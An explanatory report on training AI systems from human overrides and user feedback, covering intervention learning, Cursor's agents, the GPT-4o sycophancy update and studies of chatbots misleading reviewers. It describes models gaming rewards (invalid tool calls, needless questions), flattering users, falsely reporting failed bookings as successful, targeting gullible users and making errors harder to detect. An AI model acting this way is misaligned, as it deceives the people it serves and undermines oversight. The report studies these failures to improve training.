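| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 80% of warranted stops missing | 31% | 99% |
| 99% of warranted stops missing | 20% | 95% |
| Unwarranted stop in 80% of episodes | 47% | 92% |
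| Unwarranted stop in 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF figures vary widely between runs, often by 20 percentage points or more in either direction, so small differences in that column mean little. RIFT tolerates missing stops because bad actions are still penalized on average. If the supervisor misses 80 percent of warranted stops at random, the average penalty for a bad action shrinks from −1 to −0.2, but the action is still worse than one that never draws a stop. This wouldn't help with the exclusion at the back of the contract, because clerks never check it. Unwarranted stops do more damage because they end the attempt, so the robot never experiences what would have come next.

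RIFT is limited by the information in its prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It landed in almost half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate. Even with a good prior policy, when the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal movement, RIFT sometimes crashed into the ground, which this supervisor had never objected to.

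An insurer could use the same approach by keeping each new version of its assistant close to a version trained on well-checked decisions. Keeping it close to last month's version would help less if that version had learned mostly from the override penalty.

Pronovost and colleagues tested this in simulation rather than with human supervisors. They considered simulation better suited to testing their theory because it is difficult to control precisely when people intervene. Their experiments are good evidence of how a given pattern of interventions affects training, but we can't learn from them which patterns real reviewers produce.

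### When people step in

The simulated supervisors in these studies mostly react to the robot's current action. As the previous section described, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in after the robot's progress has stalled. They built a rule that predicts an intervention when the robot's situation has improved too little over the last several steps. On held-out data, this rule predicted 61 percent of the interventions, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on the quality of the current action.

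Neither rule predicts individual interventions well. When the progress rule predicted one, it was right 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the other rule and 8 percent for random guessing. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If this was an instruction to participants, it may explain part of the pattern.

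A person who gets impatient with stalling would eventually stop a spacecraft that hovers instead of landing, which would rule out the behavior RLIF learned. In that respect, human interventions are probably more informative than a rule about descent speed. However, a person has to watch a stall for a while before recognizing it, so the intervention comes well after whatever caused the problem. In the lander experiments, RLIF performed badly when interventions were delayed, though a fixed delay of 32 steps only roughly imitates a person losing patience.

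Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people supervise six training methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. This makes the large gains in simulation less convincing as evidence of how RLIF would perform with people. It doesn't contradict the result in which a robot arm learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes, since the tasks and equipment were different and Teegavarapu and colleagues were comparing RLIF with their own method. The ranking of the six methods also depended on which simulated supervisor the researchers used. The progress rule produced the same ranking as human supervision, but the rule based on the current action did not.

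After a person's correction, the robot was on average 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as it would have been after the best action. In demonstrations of the whole task, the ratio was 1.9. In 30 percent of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal than before. These results support Luo and colleagues' decision not to rely on copying corrections, though their assumption about when people intervene was less well supported.

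Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, which treats corrections as hints about what to try. The robot gets a bonus for the steps in which a person was steering and a separate reward for completing the task, so hovering would earn it nothing. But reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps, just as RLIF passes back penalties, and here the earlier steps are the mistakes that made the person take over. A robot could learn to make those mistakes because a takeover, with its bonus, usually follows.

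Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. One counts only the reward for the task. The other adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first estimate for later steps, so the bonus can't raise the estimated value of the mistakes before it. When Teegavarapu and colleagues removed this separation, performance fell as they increased the bonus. With the separation, a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of its attempts, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never completed the task.

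This solution requires a way to measure the robot's success independently of whether anyone intervened. For example, a camera can check that a pen is in a bowl. An insurer would need a comparable check for its claims, which a log of overrides doesn't provide.

### When it pays to show nothing

Software has an easier way to avoid objections than a robot does, since it can decline to produce anything. Cursor built this option into the training of Tab, its autocomplete model. In a simplified version of the reward, Jackson and colleagues give the model 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

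$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward than staying silent only when $p$ is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. Cursor can change this threshold by changing the rewards. With a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $b$ for rejection, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. The reward Cursor uses also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether the model can jump to another place in the code.

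The reward for acceptance gives the model a reason to show suggestions. Under a pure override penalty, with −1 for an override and 0 for everything else, showing a suggestion that has probability $p$ of being accepted earns $-(1-p)$ on average. That is never more than zero, so showing nothing is always at least as good. Similarly, a perfect landing earned the spacecraft nothing that it couldn't get by staying in the air.

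Cursor's new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the 28 percent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the suggestions that disappeared would then have been ones they didn't want. This result comes from a real log of accepts and rejects, and it suggests that a model can learn to make fewer suggestions without becoming less useful. A missing suggestion also does little harm in autocomplete, because the programmer can just type the next line.

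The calculation works less well where reviewers miss errors, because $p$ is the chance that the reviewer accepts the output, which may be quite different from the chance that it is right. The clerks in the first example of the previous section override 60 percent of wrong drafts and 5 percent of correct ones, so a draft that is certain to be wrong still has a 40 percent chance of acceptance. Its average reward under Tab's simplified scheme would be 0.15, so the assistant would have no reason to hold back any draft, however bad. With the more careful clerks, who catch 95 percent of errors and override 1 percent of correct drafts, staying silent would give a higher average reward once a draft was at least 79 percent likely to be wrong.

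The insurer could respond by raising the threshold. To withhold every draft that is more likely wrong than right, it would need a threshold of 67.5 percent for the first group of clerks. But this works only if those clerks keep catching 60 percent of errors. If they caught only 30 percent, even a draft that was certain to be wrong would get through 70 percent of the time, and the assistant would again have no reason to withhold anything. The insurer would have to keep measuring how many errors the clerks catch, which the override log alone doesn't show.

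### How Cursor's coding agent avoided bad rewards

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code, and it does longer jobs than Tab. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid a bad reward without doing the work. These are the closest public examples of the problem in a product in use, but the only account of them comes from the company that sells Composer.

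The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so they could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Training could produce this trick without any insight by the model, although Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" the trick. Suppose that on a difficult task the agent makes a valid call 98 percent of the time and a broken one 2 percent of the time. Most attempts with valid calls fail, so training makes those calls less likely. The broken calls are missing from the data, so training doesn't penalize them. Because the probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, the share of broken calls can grow even if they never earn a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls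 in the data and counting them as negative examples.

Presumably many users could see that the agent had failed, but their reactions couldn't affect the training because those examples were discarded. An engineer preparing an override log could make the same mistake by removing blank or garbled drafts, reasonably taking them for technical faults. If the assistant produces more of these drafts on claims it usually gets wrong, the cleaned log won't show that pattern.

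In a second, less obvious case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favored asking too often. Under Tab's simplified reward, making a suggestion scores better than staying silent once the chance of acceptance passes 25 percent. Because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, Composer had no point at which editing became the better choice, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the behavior. It has not explained what the quirk was or what it changed.

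This resembles the edge of the triangle between "pay" and "ask", except that a question is harder to judge than a hovering spacecraft. The same question may be sensible when the instructions are vague and a waste of time when they are clear. A reviewer who looks at questions one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, and can see the pattern only by counting how often the agent asks instead of editing.

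Cursor also reports gains from training on users' responses. In tests that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These figures describe the whole training method, so they don't show how much the two fixes contributed. Cursor gives no margins of error.

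The first figure is the kind of delayed measure that *Reading Between the Lines* recommends. The number of dissatisfied messages is more ambiguous, because it falls when the agent does better work but would also fall if users missed errors or stopped complaining. Since both measures improved, better work is the more likely explanation, at least for errors that users eventually discover.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such tricks easier to notice. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who are trying to get something done are "less forgiving". Cursor can then treat each trick as a bug report and use it to improve the training. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward has to capture what users really want.

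This is a fair point about an agent that avoids work, because a user who asked for a change and got a question can see that the change is missing. But both tricks grew while training rewarded them, and Cursor had to change the training to stop them. Cursor says it caught the fall in edits through monitoring, and it doesn't mention complaints. The argument is also weaker when the agent hands over finished work with a mistake that the user doesn't see, since nobody would report it.

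Simulated training needs similar repairs. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and occasionally adds rewards to correct them. It also penalizes the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. These habits suggest that fixing one gap in a reward is seldom enough, though some are merely annoying and they don't show that the model was avoiding objections.

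Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, working in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. They think user feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user can judge a complete outcome. That feedback will also be harder to trace to the step that caused a problem. Cursor notes in its account of Composer 2.5 that one failed tool call among hundreds has very little effect on the final reward.

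Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools, which makes the model more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the choices the model makes without the hint toward those it makes with the hint, but only at that step. This is much more specific feedback than a penalty at the end of the task. It is easy to do when the model calls a missing tool, because the error message identifies the faulty step. An unnecessary question produces no error message, so a person or another model would have to find it first.

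## Telling reviewers what they want to hear

An assistant that finishes its work can still avoid overrides by giving reviewers the answer they expect, even when it is wrong. A reviewer who holds a false belief overrides the correct answer and accepts the false one, so training on those overrides pushes the model toward the reviewer's mistake.

Suppose the insurer's contract excludes gradual leaks, with an exception for leaks hidden inside a wall. Ana, one of the clerks, knows about the exception, but Ben thinks the contract excludes every gradual leak. Each of them handles half of the claims for hidden leaks, and the insurer ought to pay all of these claims. Ana overrides 90 percent of denials and 5 percent of payments. Ben overrides 10 percent of denials and 80 percent of payments. With these invented numbers, the assistant's override rate depends on its drafts as follows:

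| What the assistant drafts | Ana overrides | Ben overrides | Override rate | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always payment | 5% | 80% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Always denial | 90% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Payment for Ana, denial for Ben | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 50% |

An assistant that can't tell who will review a draft is overridden slightly less often if it pays, because Ana objects to denials more reliably than Ben objects to payments. Denying becomes the better choice once clerks like Ben handle more than about 55 percent of these claims. But if the assistant can tell the clerks apart, it is overridden least by far when it agrees with each of them. A name in the file might be enough to tell them apart, or a note from Ben reading "gradual leak, excluded". The incentive is the same as in Prendergast's model of yes men, with Ben's note in place of the boss's opinion.

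A careless clerk lets errors through, but Ben also adds new ones. Imitation, preference pairs and the override penalty all push the model away from the right answer when Ben changes a correct payment to a denial.

When the assistant agrees with Ben, it also hides a sign that the two clerks disagree about the contract. If the assistant always pays, Ben overrides payments 16 times as often as Ana does, and a supervisor could notice this in the log and look into it. Once the assistant drafts denials for Ben, both clerks rarely object, and the difference disappears from the log.

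### How a preference for agreement enters the reward

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people giving feedback on chatbots were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for its truthfulness and other qualities. Their work suggested that RLHF contributes to sycophancy, but much of the early evidence was observational and didn't separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of the algorithm that maximizes it.

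Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat these as two steps and work out the mathematics of each. They start with a reward $r$ that is already fixed. In the idealized version of RLHF, training changes the original policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\kappa\, r(x,y)}.$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number $\kappa$ measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers.

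Now take a question in which the user states a false belief. Let $p$ be the original probability that the model agrees with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\kappa r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the others. Training changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When training pressure is weak, this means that agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Suppose the model initially agrees 30 percent of the time, and that agreeing answers earn 1 while corrections earn 0. After training, the model agrees 54 percent of the time with $\kappa = 1$ and 76 percent with $\kappa = 2$.

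A model that rarely agreed to begin with changes much less. If $p$ is 1 percent, $\kappa = 1$ raises it only to 2.7 percent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected. The protection weakens over many rounds of training, because each round can start from the slightly more agreeable model the last one produced.

Stronger training doesn't always increase agreement, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ give more weight to the highest-scoring answers as $\kappa$ grows. If most corrections score poorly but a few score far above any agreeing answer, weak training favors agreement and strong training favors correction. The reverse can also happen when a few flattering answers score high enough to outweigh many good corrections.

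In the other step, the reward comes to favor agreement. A reward model can learn whether to prefer agreement or correction only from pairs that contain one answer of each kind. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability $P$ that people choose the agreeing answer to log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. If the average log-odds over these pairs is positive, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score, provided it can represent people's preferences accurately. If it can't, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

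Because of the logarithm, a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose people compare each of ten agreeing answers with a correction. They choose nine of the agreeing answers 60 percent of the time, but the tenth, which is outrageous, only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores it slightly lower than correction. People who mildly prefer agreement may therefore still train a model to correct them, as long as they firmly reject the worst flattery.

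The mathematics applies fairly directly to preference pairs from an override log, since Ben creates one of these mixed pairs every time he changes a payment to a denial. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who wrote the question judges the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to put it in the question and then reward an answer that repeats it. An independent annotator may not share the belief. They did not test this, but in override logs the same person often fills both roles. The programmer who instructs a coding assistant usually decides whether to keep the code, and Ben reviews drafts based partly on his own notes.

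To measure how often rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with a wrong suggestion attached. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. The researchers had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?", and similar for reward models of quite different sizes.

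They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement, and more accurate on the rest. This supports the theory and also means the reward favored correction on most questions. However, the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging style. The reward models had also learned from people comparing answers to produce training data, and nobody has published the same measurement for a log of overrides.

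Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example where agreement earns 1 and correction earns 0, $\lambda$ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreement, so the model keeps agreeing 30 percent of the time. The penalty leaves existing sycophancy unchanged, but of all the ways to stop it from growing, it changes the rest of the trained policy least. Shapira and colleagues proved this but did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar term when selecting among answers.

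The penalty requires a detector that recognizes agreement, including agreement by omission, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. An insurer that knew Ben was wrong about hidden leaks could tell him so instead of using the penalty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

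The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably added to the increase in sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

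This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further in a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

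Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run its standard evaluations. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

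The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should get good ratings whether it has become more helpful or just more agreeable. The insurer would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant to reduce overrides and then approved the new version because clerks overrode it less.

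Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if user trials looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to improve its evaluations and user trials. These commitments don't end the use of user ratings as a reward. OpenAI still describes the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

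A later experiment gives clearer evidence that people reward agreement. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, writing in *Science* in March 2026, asked 11 AI models for advice on real personal problems. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean account of the research, people sided with the person asking 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of about 2,000 online stories in which most commenters had blamed the writer.

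The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to apologize or make up. They also trusted that AI more and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers didn't train a model on these reactions, and a quarrel with a friend is quite different from an insurance claim. But a company that used trust or repeat visits as a training reward would have rewarded the version that gave worse advice.

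### Training on simulated users who can be fooled

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had taken this kind of training much further in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Simulated users talked with the chatbot and rated the conversations, and the researchers converted especially high ratings into a thumbs-up and especially low ones into a thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made approved behavior more likely and disapproved behavior less likely. The updated chatbot talked with more users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped improving.

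KTO doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question, so it suits the accepts and rejects in an override log. In most of the experiments another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users. GPT-4o-mini took over in the setting where Llama's reactions were too unrealistic. Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
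|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out its dangers |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To report a false success or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | The user taking a harmful action and enjoying it | To nudge undecided users toward the action |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's opinion | To endorse even extreme opinions |

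The chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations before training, except in some of the action-advice cases. It still learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds, relying only on random variation among its own answers to find new strategies. Williams and colleagues found similar problems with Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of Llama-3-8B.

The booking experiment most resembles office work. A user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or questioned whether the user wanted to go to New York in such weather. Talking the user out of the trip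 resembles the spacecraft that avoided being stopped by never landing. The false confirmation is worse, because the user may not find out about the error until they get to the airport.

A real user would eventually discover the missing flight and complain, but the log might already contain a thumbs-up. Similarly, the log can still list accepted code as a success after the programmer has found a mistake in it.

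### How the chatbot singled out 2 percent of users

Most people wouldn't give a good rating to a therapy chatbot that encouraged a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win good ratings from them. The other users rated such answers badly. Each user came with a short background description, which implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions.

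Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, it responded in opposite ways to two users who had almost identical problems and differed only in character. The result held when the researchers used traits other than gullibility to distinguish the groups.

This is the policy in the last row of the table about Ana and Ben. The chatbot would lose good ratings from 98 percent of users by agreeing with everyone and from the other 2 percent by correcting everyone, so it scores highest by treating the two groups differently. This also makes the behavior hard to find, because someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing no gameable users ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$), and the average quality of the advice hardly changes.

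Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect it either when Williams and colleagues ran them on the trained chatbots. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users showed no difference at all.

The researchers also asked the chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Some passages described manipulating users for their own good. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating this text as the real cause of the behavior. An insurer that relied on the assistant's written reasons to catch bad drafts might find that each bad draft came with a sincere-sounding justification.

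### Why the safeguards did not solve the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix examples of safe behavior into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the public benchmarks. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the remedy worked.

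The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those it judged harmful, so that a user's thumbs-up couldn't reinforce them. For the filter, the researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried keeping the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their strengths didn't reliably help.

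In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to hide the error by talking users out of booking instead. Users still gave higher ratings when the chatbot hid the error, and the filter was much better at detecting a lie about a flight than an unhelpful question about the weather.

For therapy talk and political questions, the filter did recognize most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully, apparently from borderline conversations that the filter let through. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they pushed the chatbot toward harmful behavior. The insurer could have the same problem if a supervisor deleted Ben's clearest mistakes from the log and kept the doubtful ones, because those would still favor denial.

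These experiments show that the training method can produce targeted deception, but not how often it would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules that made users reward harmful answers, and they concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. They did not test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of people reward harmful answers, which seems plausible for a product with millions of users. The booking setting requires an even weaker assumption, because users can't see a failed tool call that the software doesn't display.

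Later evidence from real people supports the general finding but doesn't reproduce the most extreme results. The GPT-4o update made the model flatter users in general, and OpenAI did not report that it targeted particular users. In the *Science* experiments, people preferred an AI that took their side, but the AI hadn't learned to do so from their ratings.

Williams and colleagues also explain why user feedback carries a risk that paid annotation mostly avoids. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator judging its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation. Override logs are closer to user feedback in this respect, especially in an office where the same few clerks review the same kinds of claims for years and leave notes in the files.

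### How easily current models give in

Recent tests show that sycophancy is still common. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested four commercial models on 100 questions with a false assumption and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. Another language model played a mistaken user who wouldn't change their mind and objected for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. A model counted as giving in only when it asserted the false claim outright as its own view.

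| Model | False assumption: gave in by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: gave in by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own result. A person who checked 100 of the judgments agreed with 88.

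The turn-5 columns are more relevant to reviewers, since few clerks would argue with software 25 times over one claim. By then, three of the four models had already given in on at least 42 percent of the false assumptions. In Tang and colleagues' example, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on turn 12. Its reasoning text described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the answer contained no correction.

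Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models, and it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analyzed. They conclude that these models still had the right answer and were pleasing the user. This is good evidence against simple ignorance, though the doubts about scratchpads in the previous experiment apply here too. The test also measures behavior only after training, so it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

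Anthropic found sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, increased slightly. But Stanford researchers who followed known weaknesses of language models over several years found that sycophancy was one of three that got worse, Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article for a Russian science magazine. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.

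### When a model should defer to the reviewer

An assistant can change its answer after a clerk objects without being sycophantic. If Ana prefers short letters, the assistant should write her short letters, because length is partly a matter of taste. If Ben has phoned the plumber and learned that the leak was in plain view, he knows something that isn't in the file. In both cases the override rate falls because the drafts have improved.

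An opinion can also be evidence when the clerk gives no reason for it. Suppose the file suggests a 70 percent chance that the contract covers a leak, but Ben says it doesn't, and clerks are right about such questions 80 percent of the time. If Ben's judgment is independent of what the assistant found in the file, the odds of coverage change from 7:3 to

$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{7}{12},$$

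a probability of 37 percent. The assistant should now draft a denial. If the file had suggested 95 percent, the same calculation would leave 83 percent, and the assistant should keep the payment and point Ben to the exception for hidden leaks. Hearing Ben repeat the objection five times shouldn't change the result, since the repetitions add no evidence. An assistant that gives in on the sixth attempt is responding to Ben's persistence.

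A count of changed answers can't distinguish these cases. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sorts failures by whether the model was competent on the question before it was challenged. Similar overall rates had different causes. A small Llama model failed mainly because it lacked competence, a small Qwen model mainly because of true sycophancy, and a GPT model for both reasons. The researchers always knew the right answer because the questions were multiple choice, but an insurer often won't.

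An override log makes it even harder to tell an informed correction from a mistaken one. If Ben changes a payment to a denial without writing down why, the row looks the same whether he phoned the plumber or misremembered the contract. A model trained on the log will learn to defer in both situations. Penalizing all agreement with Ben would instead teach the model to resist his corrections even when he had spoken to the plumber.

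## Making errors harder to find or contest

Agreeing with Ben lowers the override rate because Ben already has an opinion about hidden leaks. On most claims, clerks have no opinion until they open the file. Whether they then override a wrong draft depends on what they find there and how much weight they give it, and the wording of the draft can affect both.

The error may become less visible. Suppose an early version of the assistant denies the kitchen-floor claim and writes that the file contains no repair invoice. The clerk sees an invoice in the list of attachments and looks into it. A later version denies the claim without mentioning invoices, so nothing in the letter contradicts the list.

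The error can also take longer to check. If the denial cites nine documents without page numbers, a check that used to take two minutes might take twenty, and a clerk with forty files waiting may skip it.

The wording can also make the clerk more confident that the draft is right. Suppose the letter cites an engineer's assessment of long-term seepage, although no engineer looked at the floor. The clerk finds the plumber's invoice, which is enough to reverse the denial, but assumes the engineer knew better.

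The detection rate $d$ is the product of three shares:

$$d = \text{checked} \times \text{found} \times \text{overridden}.$$

$d$ is the product of three shares: the share of wrong drafts that clerks check, the share of errors in those drafts that they find, and the share of found errors that they override. If clerks check 75 percent of wrong drafts, find 80 percent of the errors in them and override every error they find, $d$ is 60 percent, as in the earlier example. Halving any of these shares also halves $d$, which lowers the override rate and leaves more hidden errors.

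The split is a simplification, since a confident letter can also discourage the clerk from checking at all. It is still useful because the cases need different remedies, even though the log records an acceptance in each. More time per claim would help with the nine documents but not with the imaginary engineer.

### An experiment with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) is the best-known test of whether training has these effects on people. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, one model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters,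 which is small by current standards.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the "general" one on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

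People then reviewed outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. For the reading task, 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more money for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues had already dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round or simply agreed with the model.

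| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Reviewers' mistakes, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the detection rate $d$ fell from 59.0 percent, when reviewers accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers, to 34.9 percent. Wen and colleagues calculated these acceptance figures only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the difference. By the end, reviewers judging the reading answers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, worse than chance.

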